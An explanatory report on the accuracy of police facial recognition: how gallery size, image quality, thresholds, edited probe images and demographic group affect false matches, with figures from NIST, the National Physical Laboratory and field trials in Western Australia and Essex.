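The laboratory tested the software on video of 401 volunteers walking past live police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each. The software raised seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, and they involved only three people. The group averages in the laboratory's tables imply that one woman accounted for five of the seven, on about half of her walks. If false alerts fell on people at random, seven alerts would almost certainly have involved six or seven different people.

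An average rate is therefore misleading for an individual. Almost all the volunteers could walk past without triggering an alert, but this woman had about a 50% chance of triggering one each time, presumably because somebody in the 180,000 photographs looked like her. A watchlist one tenth the size would probably leave out that photograph, and she could then walk past without an alert. If it included the photograph, police might stop her repeatedly.

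The average is still useful for the crowd as a whole. The laboratory estimated that 35,000 people passed the cameras on one day in Oxford Street. In a crowd of that size, police would expect about six false alerts at a rate of 1 in 5,700, and fewer than one at a rate of 1 in 57,000.

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) tested the formula in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*. They built galleries of up to 2,000 people from a collection of police mugshots and searched them with the open-source network ArcFace. They then compared the measured FPIR with the rate predicted by a version of the formula that allows for differences between groups. They set a lenient threshold, which gave about one false match per thousand comparisons, so even these small galleries produced many errors.

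The formula usually overestimated the false positive identification rate, by as much as 24 percentage points. For women searched against a gallery of 500 women and 500 men, it gives a rate of about 89 percent, while the measured rate was about 66 percent. For light-skinned people, it underestimated the rate by up to 14 points. The researchers suggest that a few lookalikes in the data may have caused this underestimate.

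Clustering like that in the Corsight test could explain the formula's pessimistic results. If 100 false matches fall at random across 100 searches, about 63 searches will have at least one. If all 100 fall in ten searches, the other 90 will have none. The formula is a reasonable guide to how risk grows with the size of the gallery, but its output is not a reliable error rate for a real system.

The formula does not apply to algorithms that adjust their scores for gallery size. According to NIST, some of these keep FPIR constant as the gallery grows. That is an improvement for live systems and others that depend on a threshold, but it helps little when an investigator searches without one, because the search still ranks someone first. A police force can find out whether its software keeps FPIR constant only by running searches against galleries of different sizes.

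### Why a larger gallery finds a better lookalike

The highest-scoring wrong candidate will usually score higher in a large gallery than in a small one, just as the tallest person in a crowd of 24,000 will usually be taller than the tallest in a crowd of 500. The score for a true match comes from two photographs of the same person, so adding strangers to the gallery does not change it. As a gallery grows, the best wrong score therefore rises towards the true match's score, and it becomes harder to tell a lookalike from the person police want.

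A 2024 study led by Gabriella Pangelinan, a face recognition researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, found that scores in non-mated searches, where the person searched for is not in the gallery, rose as the number of people in the gallery increased, while scores for true matches stayed largely the same (summarised in Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*). NIST observed the same tendency on a much larger scale, in 331,254 non-mated searches of galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people.

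Argueta and colleagues also measured the effect themselves. Witnesses had picked innocent people, among them Robert Dillon of Florida, from photo lineups after a face search, and the researchers wanted to know whether large galleries made this more likely. They took mugshots of eight men, removed each man's own photographs from three galleries, and recorded the cosine similarity of the best remaining candidate:

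| Photographs in the gallery | Average similarity of the best wrong candidate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.181 |
| 5,000 | 0.249 |
| 24,000 | 0.406 |

With only eight men, the exact values are uncertain, and only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries was statistically significant. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the mugshot collection, which may have affected the result. Similarity rose more between 5,000 and 24,000 photographs than between 500 and 5,000, although the gallery grew by a smaller factor. The direction agrees with the other studies, but extending these numbers to a gallery of millions would be rash.

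A large gallery can also push the right person out of first place in a mated search. Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2019), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, simulated this with ten artificial biometric features per person. Each time the gallery doubled, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell by about the same amount, and at 64,000 people it was below 15 percent. More features could offset the loss, and the number needed grew only with the logarithm of the gallery size. This helps explain why a face recognition network with several hundred numbers per face can work with galleries of millions of people.

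#### People of the same group

Strangers who share the sex, ethnicity and age of the person in the probe image are the most likely to be falsely matched. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women. This is because two different women match far more often than a woman and a man. Drozdowski and colleagues found matches in 0.414 percent of comparisons between different women and 0.031 percent of comparisons between a woman and a man. At those rates, adding 1,000 women to a gallery would add about four expected false matches to every search for a woman, while adding 1,000 men would add about 0.3.

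NIST therefore calculates the expected number of false matches group by group. For a person from group i, it is

n₁ × fᵢ₁ + n₂ × fᵢ₂ + …

where n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery, fᵢ₁ is the false match rate between group i and group 1, and so on.

Because of this, an algorithm that is equally accurate for two groups can still falsely match members of one group far more often. Drozdowski and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which the false match rate is 1 in 2,000 comparisons between people from the same group, whichever group it is, and 1 in 100,000 between people from different groups. If a gallery holds 900 people from one group and 100 from the other, the formula gives a non-mated search a 36 percent chance of a false match for someone from the larger group and a 6 percent chance for someone from the smaller group. If police have arrested one group more often,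 its members fill more of the mugshot gallery, and a search for an innocent member of that group is more likely to return a false match.

A face search's error rates depend partly on the demographic mix of the gallery. The test gallery in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) has almost nine times as many East Asian women as West African women, and NIST warns that the resulting error rates do not generalise to other galleries.

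#### The case for large galleries

A larger gallery is, however, more likely to contain the person police are looking for. Adding that person turns a non-mated search, in which they are missing from the gallery, into a mated one. With a good picture, modern software nearly always ranks the right person first in a mated search, as the searches of the Police National Database photographs showed. A gallery that covered almost everybody would leave few non-mated searches. Clearview AI reports having more than 70 billion images, but nobody outside the company can tell how many people they show.

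The argument works best when a gallery is nearly complete, and most police galleries are not. Mugshot galleries include only people police have arrested, and state licence photographs leave out visitors, children and many people who do not drive. A gallery is most dangerous when it is large enough to contain a close lookalike but does not contain the culprit.

### What a "93 percent match" means

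Suppose a search returns an innocent man's licence photograph as a "93 percent match". Like the 85 percent in Richardson's case, this score is not a probability, so it does not mean there is a 7 percent chance of a mistake, though most people would read it that way.

The software calculates the score from two embeddings alone, and the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) notes that the code for this is usually quite simple. The probability that the man is the culprit also depends on information that the comparison doesn't include: how many other people look like the culprit, whether the culprit is in the gallery, and where the man was at the time of the crime.

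The match percentage depends partly on the scale the developer chooses. Suppose a developer replaces scores that run from 0 to 1 with their square roots. A score of 0.86 becomes 0.93, and the software reports a 93 percent match instead of 86 percent. The candidates stay in the same order. If the developer also takes the square root of the threshold, every search returns the same people, so the evidence against the man is no stronger.

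Developers choose different scales, as the scores for the two photographs of John Lennon showed. NIST says the right threshold often depends on the software version too, so a police force that updates its software may need a new threshold even if the supplier and the scale stay the same.

Essex Police said it would set its live facial recognition system to a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false positive rates fair between groups. Biometric Update reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software, whereas Essex used Corsight's. A user can't infer from a score of 0.6 in NEC's software what a score of 0.6 or 60 means in Corsight's.

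#### From a score to a probability

To work out how likely a result is to be right, an investigator needs to know how often police search for people who are in the gallery. In the National Physical Laboratory's results for the Police National Database software, at a threshold of 0.80, searches for people in the gallery returned the right person 99.0 percent of the time, and searches for people not in it returned somebody 2.7 percent of the time. If police ran 1,000 searches and 100 were for people in the gallery, about 99 would return the right person. About 24 of the other 900 would return only innocent people. The right person would then appear in 99 of 123 results, or about 80 percent.

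The same calculation gives very different answers under other conditions:

| Share of searches that are mated | Results that include the right person, threshold 0.80 | Results that include the right person, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 3% |

Every row uses the same software with the same error rates, and only the share of mated searches changes. Police seldom know that share. It may also differ between groups, and Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, point out that nobody can compare groups' false positive rates in real use without knowing each group's share.

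The table describes the average result, but other evidence can make a particular match much more or less likely to be right. Jalil Richardson's time cards made his match very unlikely to be right, whatever score the software gave it.

### Can software detect that the person is missing?

Pangelinan and colleagues propose checking whether the person in a search photo is in the gallery by running the search through ten networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. If the person is in the gallery, all ten should rank that person first. If not, the networks will tend to rank different strangers first. The method accepts a result only if all ten networks rank the same person first.

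They tested it with mugshots of 2,123 men, in galleries of up to about 13,000 people, and compared it with two ways of setting a threshold. One threshold was fixed in advance using good pictures. The other was the best possible threshold for each kind of picture, which police could not set in practice because they would have to know the right answers beforehand. These are the results for a gallery of 12,500 people, with the original mugshots and with copies reduced to 14 by 14 pixels:

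| Method | Mated searches accepted, good pictures | Non-mated searches accepted, good pictures | Mated searches accepted, tiny pictures | Non-mated searches accepted, tiny pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Best possible threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% | 64.1% | 34.6% |
| Ten networks in agreement | 100% | 6.1% | 33.2% | 1.6% |

With tiny pictures, the fixed threshold accepted no innocent people, but it also missed almost everyone it should have found. An investigator who gets no result from a bad picture may be tempted to lower the threshold. Even the best possible lower threshold accepted a stranger in about a third of searches for people who were not in the gallery. The ten networks rarely accepted a stranger, but they missed two thirds of the people who were in the gallery.

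Several networks can agree on the wrong person. With good pictures, all ten ranked the same innocent man first in about 6 percent of non-mated searches, where the man in the probe image is not in the database, presumably because the two men looked alike. Pangelinan and colleagues report that when all ten networks agreed, they had the right person at least 97 percent of the time, but this covers only mated searches, where the person is in the database. In a non-mated search, any match they agree on is wrong because the right person is not there to be found.

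Picture quality mattered much more than gallery size in this test, but the researchers caution that their galleries were tiny by police standards. The ten networks might return the same lookalike more often when searching a gallery of millions of people.

Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues use a different clue, which requires only one network but more than one photograph of each person. If the top candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top. If those photographs are far down the list, the top-ranked one may have scored well by chance. The Michigan search had a similar warning sign, because Robert Williams's current licence photograph was missing from both candidate lists.

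## Do laboratory accuracy figures hold for police images?

Most of the error rates given so far come from good photographs, with the person facing the camera in decent light. A still from a shop's security camera is often dark, blurred and taken from above. Police forces and suppliers nevertheless cite tests on good photographs, above all NIST's, as evidence that their searches are reliable.

### How NIST tests a face search

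Developers send NIST their software in a compiled form that hides how it works. NIST tests the software on photographs the developers have never seen, so they cannot tune it to those images. NIST fills a gallery with photographs of known people, searches for people who are in the gallery (mated searches) and people who are not (non-mated searches), and counts the mistakes.

What counts as a miss depends on the mode. In investigation mode, which has no threshold, the software misses if it does not rank the right person first. In identification mode, the software misses if the right person scores below a threshold, which NIST sets so that only a small, fixed share of searches for people who aren't in the database return anybody. The identification standard is usually stricter, so a supplier can quote two quite different miss rates for the same software and photographs.

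The supplier Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* lists these among the scenarios:

| Probe image | Gallery photographs | Gallery size |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | Mugshots | 1.6 million and 12 million |
| Webcam picture | Mugshots | 1.6 million |
| Profile view | Mugshots | 1.6 million |
| Border crossing picture | Visa photographs | 1.6 million |
| Kiosk picture | Visa photographs | 1.6 million |

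None of these probes is a still from a security camera. For the 2019 edition of its test, NIST used 26.6 million portraits, 3.2 million webcam pictures, 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs, and 200,000 side views. More than four fifths were portraits, though the smaller sets included people who were not posing for an official camera.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that its algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot tests. It also came first in searches of visa photographs with border pictures, where it made over 40 percent fewer errors than the company's 2025 version. The announcement gives ranks but no error rates. It would matter to an investigator whether a 40 percent cut took the software from 50 misses per 1,000 searches to 30 or from 5 to 3.

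In February 2023 Idemia's algorithm searched a gallery of 12 million faces and found the right person in 99.88 percent of mugshot searches, missing about one in 800. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that it had correctly matched 99.88 percent "of 12 million faces", confusing the size of the gallery with the number of searches. Idemia led on mugshots, but CloudWalk led on profile and border pictures, and SenseTime on webcam pictures. A police force that chose the winner of the mugshot test would not necessarily have had the best software for its own images.

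Even official photographs can be hard to match if they are old. Grother reports that Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men when it searched for people ten years after they were photographed at the border as young teenagers. He also used 2026 algorithms to search for his own 2004 portrait. With one picture he did not appear among the first 50 candidates, and with another only one algorithm found him, in fifteenth place.

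### What the test leaves out

NIST tests algorithms, but a police search also depends on the settings, the probe image and the person who reviews the result. The police force decides whether to use a threshold, how high to set it and how many candidates to look at. It may also run an old version of the software, which Grother lists as a risk because algorithms improve quickly.

In the 2018 edition of its test, NIST stated that the accuracy of human reviewers in forensic work was out of scope, as were the causes of recognition failures. It evaluated recognition of people in video separately. Grother treats the algorithm and the human as one system whose false alarm rate depends on both, and he notes that NIST's benchmarks are not a certification.

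The probe images differ from police images partly because NIST has to keep its data clean. NIST (2021) removed some pictures that did not belong in its mugshot sets, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the subject. This lowered every algorithm's miss rate. NIST was right to remove them from a mugshot test, but security cameras also record T-shirts and posters, and a detective may have only one still to work with.

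Bad pictures still cause errors, even with better algorithms. Grother lists very poor quality first among the remaining causes, ahead of long-term ageing, children's faces and injuries.

### An experiment with degraded faces

Few researchers can test software on real police images, because they would need to know who is in each one. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) avoids this problem by using synthetic faces.

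The researchers generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a network that produces realistic portraits. A second program labelled each face by sex, race and age. They removed children and pictures they could not edit, which left 44,438 faces. From these they drew a gallery of 167 faces with roughly the racial mix of the United States, and 167 probe faces, 83 of them in the gallery and 84 not.

They then degraded the probes in one way at a time:

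- **Contrast and brightness.** A pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The researchers multiplied every value by a number between 0.25 and 4 to change the contrast, or added up to 100 to make the picture brighter.
- **Motion blur.** They replaced each pixel with the average of its neighbours in a horizontal line, as if the person had moved sideways.
- **Resolution.** They shrank the picture, in the worst case to 1 percent of its original scale, and enlarged it again, which left visible blocks.
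- **Pose.** They used a second network to turn the head.

For the search they used the open-source network ArcFace with its developers' recommended threshold. Every gallery face that passed the threshold counted as a match. They repeated the procedure 256 times with new random samples.

#### Blur hides people, and clear pictures produce lookalikes

As the pictures got worse, the software missed more people who were in the gallery. Blur and low resolution had the largest effect, while brightness and contrast mattered less.

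Bad pictures generally produced fewer false positives. False positives were most common when the probe was close to its original quality. Cuellar and colleagues explain that a good picture gives higher similarity scores for both true and false matches. As the picture deteriorates, both kinds of score fall, so fewer false matches score above a fixed threshold.

Low contrast and excess brightness were exceptions and could produce many false positives, possibly because these edits remove details that distinguish one face from another. The experiment did not test this explanation. If two areas of skin have pixel values of 170 and 220, adding 100 to brighten the picture gives 270 and 320. The maximum is 255, so both areas become pure white and the difference between them disappears. Multiplying the original values by 0.25 to lower the contrast gives about 43 and 55, which leaves a dark picture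 with only a quarter of the original difference.

The researchers plot their error rates as curves, and the one comparison they quantify in the text is that the highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. The two rates seem to have different denominators, so this comparison may not mean that innocent people face little risk. As described, the method counts misses among the 83 people who were there to be found, but it appears to count false positives among all comparisons between different faces. If so, even with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, searching 167 photographs for someone who isn't in them would have about a 15 percent chance of returning a stranger, by the formula for large galleries.

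Women and Black people generally had higher error rates, and Black women had the highest. As the pictures got worse, the differences between groups shrank for false positives and grew for misses.

#### Why a missed match can still become a wrong name

The finding that blur mainly causes misses depends on the fixed threshold. In a search without one, blur can lower the right person's score until a stranger ranks first, so the search returns a wrong name instead of no match. An investigator who lowers the threshold after a search returns nothing also loses much of the protection against false matches, as the test with 14-by-14-pixel mugshots showed. Searching with a poor picture is therefore fairly safe only if police accept that it may return nothing.

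Clear pictures carry a different risk. In an experiment by Cuellar and colleagues, false positives were most common when the picture looked ideal, and they point out that this is also when investigators are least likely to question a result. A rule that requires caution only with blurred images would not address this risk.

#### What synthetic faces cannot show

Artificial faces let researchers change one feature of a picture and keep everything else the same. But the matching task in the experiment was easier than police work in three ways. The probe was an edited copy of the picture in the gallery, so the person had not aged, changed hairstyle or gained weight between two photographs. The gallery held 167 faces instead of millions. Each probe had a single defect, whereas a real still may be dark, blurred and tilted at once.

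Other features of the study could have made the software look worse. The researchers set it to produce an embedding even when it could not find a face, which a police system might not do. They also used a StyleGAN3 setting that keeps faces closer to the average and so reduces their variety. If the artificial faces resembled each other more than real ones do, the software would have produced extra false positives.

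Cuellar and colleagues describe their results as a likely lower bound on real performance because of the pictures in which no face was found. That is too confident, since the tiny gallery and the matching originals inflate the measured performance. The shapes of the curves are more informative than their heights, but they come from only one algorithm.

Grother's evidence conflicts with part of the experiment's results. He warns that low resolution can raise the false match rate, and shows that turning the head to one side can raise both false matches and misses. In the experiment, low resolution reduced false positives and pose had little effect on them. Differences in algorithms and pictures could easily explain the disagreement. A police force would have to run both mated and non-mated searches with degraded pictures to find out whether either pattern applies to its own software.

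### When police change the picture

An officer with a poor probe image may try to improve it. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, described one case in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). New York detectives had a pixelated image of a man who appeared to be stealing beer from a pharmacy, and their search found nothing useful. One of them thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked a candidate from the results, and police arrested him.

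The software may have worked perfectly in that search, but it compared faces with Harrelson's. Its accuracy on good photographs was therefore no evidence that the candidate was the man in the shop. That link depended on the detective's impression that the man resembled Harrelson, which no benchmark measures.

Cuellar and colleagues cite a less obvious edit from a later report by Garvie, in which an officer copied facial features from high-resolution images and pasted them onto a low-quality picture of a suspect before searching. The network calculates an embedding from the whole face it receives and cannot distinguish the pasted features from the suspect's own. The resulting list of numbers represents a person who does not exist, so the closest photograph in the gallery may show somebody who looks as much like the source of the pasted features as like the suspect.

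Such edits also remove a useful warning. When a blurred picture returns no candidates, the investigator at least learns that it doesn't contain enough information for a match. With sharp new features added, the same picture may score well against somebody. If clear pictures produce more false positives, as in the synthetic-face experiment, an edit can produce a convincing false match where the original picture would have produced none.

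Sharpening and enlarging raise a similar problem. Enlarging a low-resolution picture cannot fully restore its lost detail. Software that produces a sharp face from a few pixels must fill in the rest based on the faces it was trained on. An officer who photographs a monitor with a phone also unintentionally alters the face by adding glare, the pattern of the screen's pixels and another round of compression.

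Some adjustments are harmless, such as cropping a picture or correcting its rotation, which add no facial features and which the software does itself. Brightening a dark picture is riskier because of the lost detail described above. Keeping the original and recording every change would let someone else repeat the search with the unedited picture and see whether the same person still comes up.

### Western Australia and the choice of denominator

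Researchers can count wrong alerts from live facial recognition in the field because officers can ask the person who they are. Searches of old stills rarely allow this check.

Police in Western Australia scanned passers-by from marked vehicles between 22 June and 31 October 2026, using NEC's NeoFace software. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported the results after three months, and the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final ones. The police published the wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts gives a much larger figure:

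| | After three months | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

Both percentages are correct. The police figure, about one face wrongly flagged in 153,000, is the relevant one for a passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about one in 32. Quoting 0.00065 percent to that officer would make the alert seem nearly 5,000 times less likely to be wrong than it was.

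Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls 0.00065 percent a false match rate. But the police divided false matches by faces scanned, not by comparisons with the watchlist, so their figure is closer to a false positive identification rate. It also counts faces rather than people, so a commuter who passed the cameras ten times could be counted ten times.

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many wanted people walk past. In Western Australia, 283 alerts were correct and nine were wrong. If a tenth as many wanted people had passed and the software had still raised nine wrong alerts, about one alert in four would have been wrong. Something like this may happen at family events such as the Perth Royal Show, where police scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate of wrong alerts per face scanned, one or two of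 those 15 would be wrong, or about a tenth.

Bill Rowlings, the head of Civil Liberties Australia, proposed another denominator, the 122 people arrested. He argued that the error rate will be known only when they have been to court, and that it would be 50 percent if half were not convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). This is a fair way to judge whether the arrests were worthwhile, but a poor measure of recognition, because a court may acquit someone whom the software identified correctly.

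Police Commissioner Col Blanch said none of the nine wrong alerts led to an arrest and each ended in a conversation. This is good evidence that officers checked the alerts before acting. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre objected that every wrong match still means police may stop and question a real person. She also asked whether scanning more than a million faces is proportionate, a question that a low error rate cannot settle.

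Neither percentage includes people on the watchlist whom the cameras failed to recognise. Police would have to put volunteers on the list and send them past the cameras to measure how often this happens, as the National Physical Laboratory does in its tests. A force could reduce its wrong alerts to zero by setting the threshold so high that no face could trigger an alert, and the published figures would not show how many wanted people it had missed.

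#### When 99.9997 percent accuracy means very little

Essex Police reported one wrong alert in 383,356 scans. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives this as an accuracy of 99.9997 percent. Of the 61 alerts, 1.6 percent were wrong, which is also a good result.

But the larger figure counts every stranger the software ignored as a correct result. If police had left the system switched off, it would have missed the 60 people it correctly recognised but been "right" about the other 383,296 faces, an accuracy of 99.98 percent. Almost any system scores highly on this measure when nearly everyone it scans is a stranger.

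One wrong alert is also too few to estimate the rate reliably. If the true rate were one in 100,000, nearly four times the observed rate, police would still have about a one in ten chance of seeing no more than one wrong alert in that many scans.

Field results nevertheless appear to have improved. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that false alerts have declined since South Wales Police began live deployments in 2017. Critics who present early figures as current are as misleading as suppliers who quote only the share of faces.

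These results come from live trials in which police positioned the cameras, chose the watchlists and could question the person in front of them. A detective with a still from someone else's camera has none of these advantages. The results are therefore encouraging for live recognition, but they cannot show the error rate for searches of stored images.

### How much a benchmark score is worth

Suppliers present NIST's results as evidence of how their systems perform in actual use. IDEMIA Public Security calls the test one of the industry's "most demanding and operationally relevant" evaluations and says it covers real-world scenarios, including law enforcement investigations. ROC (2025), an American supplier, cites its own NIST results as support for "massive investigative searches".

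Defenders of the NIST benchmark have a reasonable case. NIST uses enormous galleries. It is independent, so a company cannot simply buy a good score, and it keeps its pictures secret, so a company cannot train its software on the answers. Software that fails with clear mugshots is unlikely to do better with blurred stills. The benchmark also recorded large improvements in the same years that wrong alerts fell in South Wales, although police there may have changed their settings and cameras as well.

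Cuellar and colleagues say that most evaluations use high-quality images, while many of the images police work with are of lower quality. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a campaign group, says the error rates of police systems in the field remain uncertain because little audited data is public. In the Western Australian trial, for example, the police published their own count of wrong alerts and will evaluate the trial internally.

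Some suppliers accept part of the criticism. Corsight's president, Rob Watts, said of the Essex results that accuracy is "also a matter of settings". A shopping centre might want few alerts, he said, while police pursuing an armed murderer would accept weaker matches. His colleague Tony Porter said that drawing the watchlist from local suspects improved accuracy. If both are right, another force that buys the same software cannot assume it will match the Essex figures.

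Cuellar and colleagues are not opposed to the technology. They argue that even with poor pictures it is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, and they compare these published error rates:

| | Faces | Fingerprints | Firearms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.01% |
| Misses | 0.06% | 7.5% | 0.37% |

The comparison favors face recognition because its figures come from a NIST test of one-to-one verification with good photographs, while the fingerprint study used latent prints, the often partial marks that people leave on surfaces. At the face recognition test's false positive rate of one in a million per comparison, a search of the British police collection would give about 19 false matches. The researchers also caution that the studies behind the table have been criticized for their methods.

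NIST's scores are a good basis for choosing between algorithms, especially when the test pictures resemble the buyer's. But they are weak evidence that a particular match from a security camera is correct. They are weakest for old stills and edited pictures, which may be kinds of image that nobody has tested.

Cuellar and colleagues suggest measuring the blur, brightness and other properties of each police image and looking up the expected error rate for that quality. Their own error-rate curves are not ready for this use because they come from artificial faces and a gallery of 167. A police force could produce better curves by filming volunteers with ordinary shop cameras and searching for them in its real gallery, first with their photographs included and then without them.

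## Are some people misidentified more often, and can a stricter threshold fix it?

A police force that tested its software on volunteers would have to choose them carefully, because error rates can differ greatly between groups of people. This became widely known in 2018 through *Gender Shades*, a study led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. Those programs don't identify people, but the study prompted NIST to look for similar differences in face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

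NIST reported in December 2019 that many algorithms, though not all, produced more false positives for some groups than for others. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), by the supplier CaraComp, summarises the results as showing that the rates could differ by ten or even a hundred times. Misses varied much less. A ratio alone doesn't show how large the risk is, since one in a million is a hundred times higher than one in 100 million but still a very low rate for a single comparison. The algorithms NIST tested are also about seven years old, but police do not always replace old software, and the version that searches the UK's Police National Database dates from 2020.

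### The British test

That version is FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, made by the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. It recruited them from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. 168 were White, 111 were Black, 98 were Asian, and the rest were of mixed or other ethnicity. Each volunteer posed for custody-style photographs in even light and for phone and camera pictures indoors and outdoors, and all but one also took selfies.

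The laboratory then built a gallery from about 180,000 custody photographs supplied by the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, White women and White men. These equal numbers removed the effect of an unbalanced gallery, described earlier. The laboratory then ran its 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches.

The group rates given at the start, 0.04 percent for White, 4.0 percent for Asian and 5.5 percent for Black volunteers, are the false positive identification rates (FPIR) at a threshold of 0.80. Splitting each group by sex reveals a further difference:

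| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Women accounted for almost all of the average false positive rate among Black volunteers. At a threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match, compared with about one in 250 for a Black man.

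The FPIR was also higher for younger people, at 5.2 percent for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over. Biometric Update lists older people among those with higher error rates, but the laboratory found that they had a lower false positive rate.

Newspapers reported that the software produces false positives almost 100 times more often for Black women than for White women. That ratio comes from dividing 9.9 percent by 0.1 percent, but the 0.1 percent figure is very uncertain. Its standard error, a measure of how much a result could vary by chance, is also 0.1 percent, as one would expect if a single White woman accounted for every false positive in her group. With two or three such women among the 82 volunteers, the ratio might have been 50 or 30. Even so, the difference between White volunteers and the other two groups is far too large to be explained by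 chance.

These results seem to contradict The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, in which researchers argue that the systems now used in Britain are not less accurate for non-white faces. They cite the laboratory's finding that the software returns the right person in 99 percent of cases. That figure is the true positive identification rate (TPIR), and at a threshold of 0.80 it was almost the same for all three ethnic groups, between 98.7 and 99.4 percent. The researchers are right about searches for people who are in the gallery, but their argument fails when the person is not in the gallery, because the software was then much more likely to return a stranger for some groups than for others.

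### What a candidate is worth

The earlier calculation of how likely a result is to be right used average error rates, but the answer differs between groups. The formula behind it is Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the share of searches that are mated, then for a search that returns a candidate:

chance that the search is mated = (p × TPIR) / (p × TPIR + (1 − p) × FPIR)

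The illustration below assumes that 10 percent of searches are mated, that the TPIR is 99 percent, and that both figures are the same for every group. It also assumes that police use a threshold of 0.80, pictures as good as the laboratory's, and a gallery like the one in the test. Of every 1,000 searches for people in a group, 100 are then mated, and 99 of those return the right person:

| Group | FPIR | Mated searches that return the right person | Non-mated searches that return somebody | Chance that a search with a candidate is mated |
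|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 99 | 0.4 | 99.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 99 | 4 | 96% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 99 | 36 | 73% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99 | 50 | 67% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 | 89 | 53% |

A candidate returned in a search for a White person is therefore strong evidence that the person is in the gallery, while one returned in a search for a Black woman is little better than a coin toss. The software may give both candidates the same score, and the investigator will not be able to tell from the screen that the second deserves much more doubt.

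The 10 percent is an assumption, and real figures may be lower. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 positive matches or leads in 3,813 Police Scotland searches of the Police National Database (1.5 percent). The other people were not necessarily missing from the gallery, because a search can also fail when the picture is bad. If the person were in the gallery in only 2 percent of searches, the chance would fall to 98 percent for White people and 17 percent for Black women.

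These are still not probabilities that a named candidate committed the crime, since even a mated search can return strangers.

### What a stricter threshold changes

At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group, but its true positive identification rate fell to 91.9 percent overall, and the fall was uneven across groups. The software found 97.9 percent of the Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent of the White volunteers and 86.9 percent of the Black volunteers. It missed 17 percent of the Black men and 1 percent of the Asian men.

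A miss generally does little harm to the person in the picture, because police treat them as if they had no photograph on file. The harm falls on the victim of the crime and anyone the offender hurts later. A higher threshold is clearly better for an innocent person in the gallery.

A single threshold is also not equally strict for everyone. Asian volunteers had more false positives than White volunteers but fewer misses, which suggests that their scores ran higher for both correct and incorrect matches. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for Asian faces alone would largely correct this, giving them an FPIR of 0.2 percent and a TPIR of 99.2 percent, close to the rates for White volunteers at 0.80 (0.04 percent and 98.7 percent).

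Raising the threshold works less well for Black faces. At a threshold of 0.85, the FPIR for Black volunteers was still 0.6 percent, and the TPIR had fallen to 96.8 percent. The software is worse at telling Black people apart, and changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Setting a separate threshold for each race would also require someone, or another program, to classify the unknown person by race before every search.

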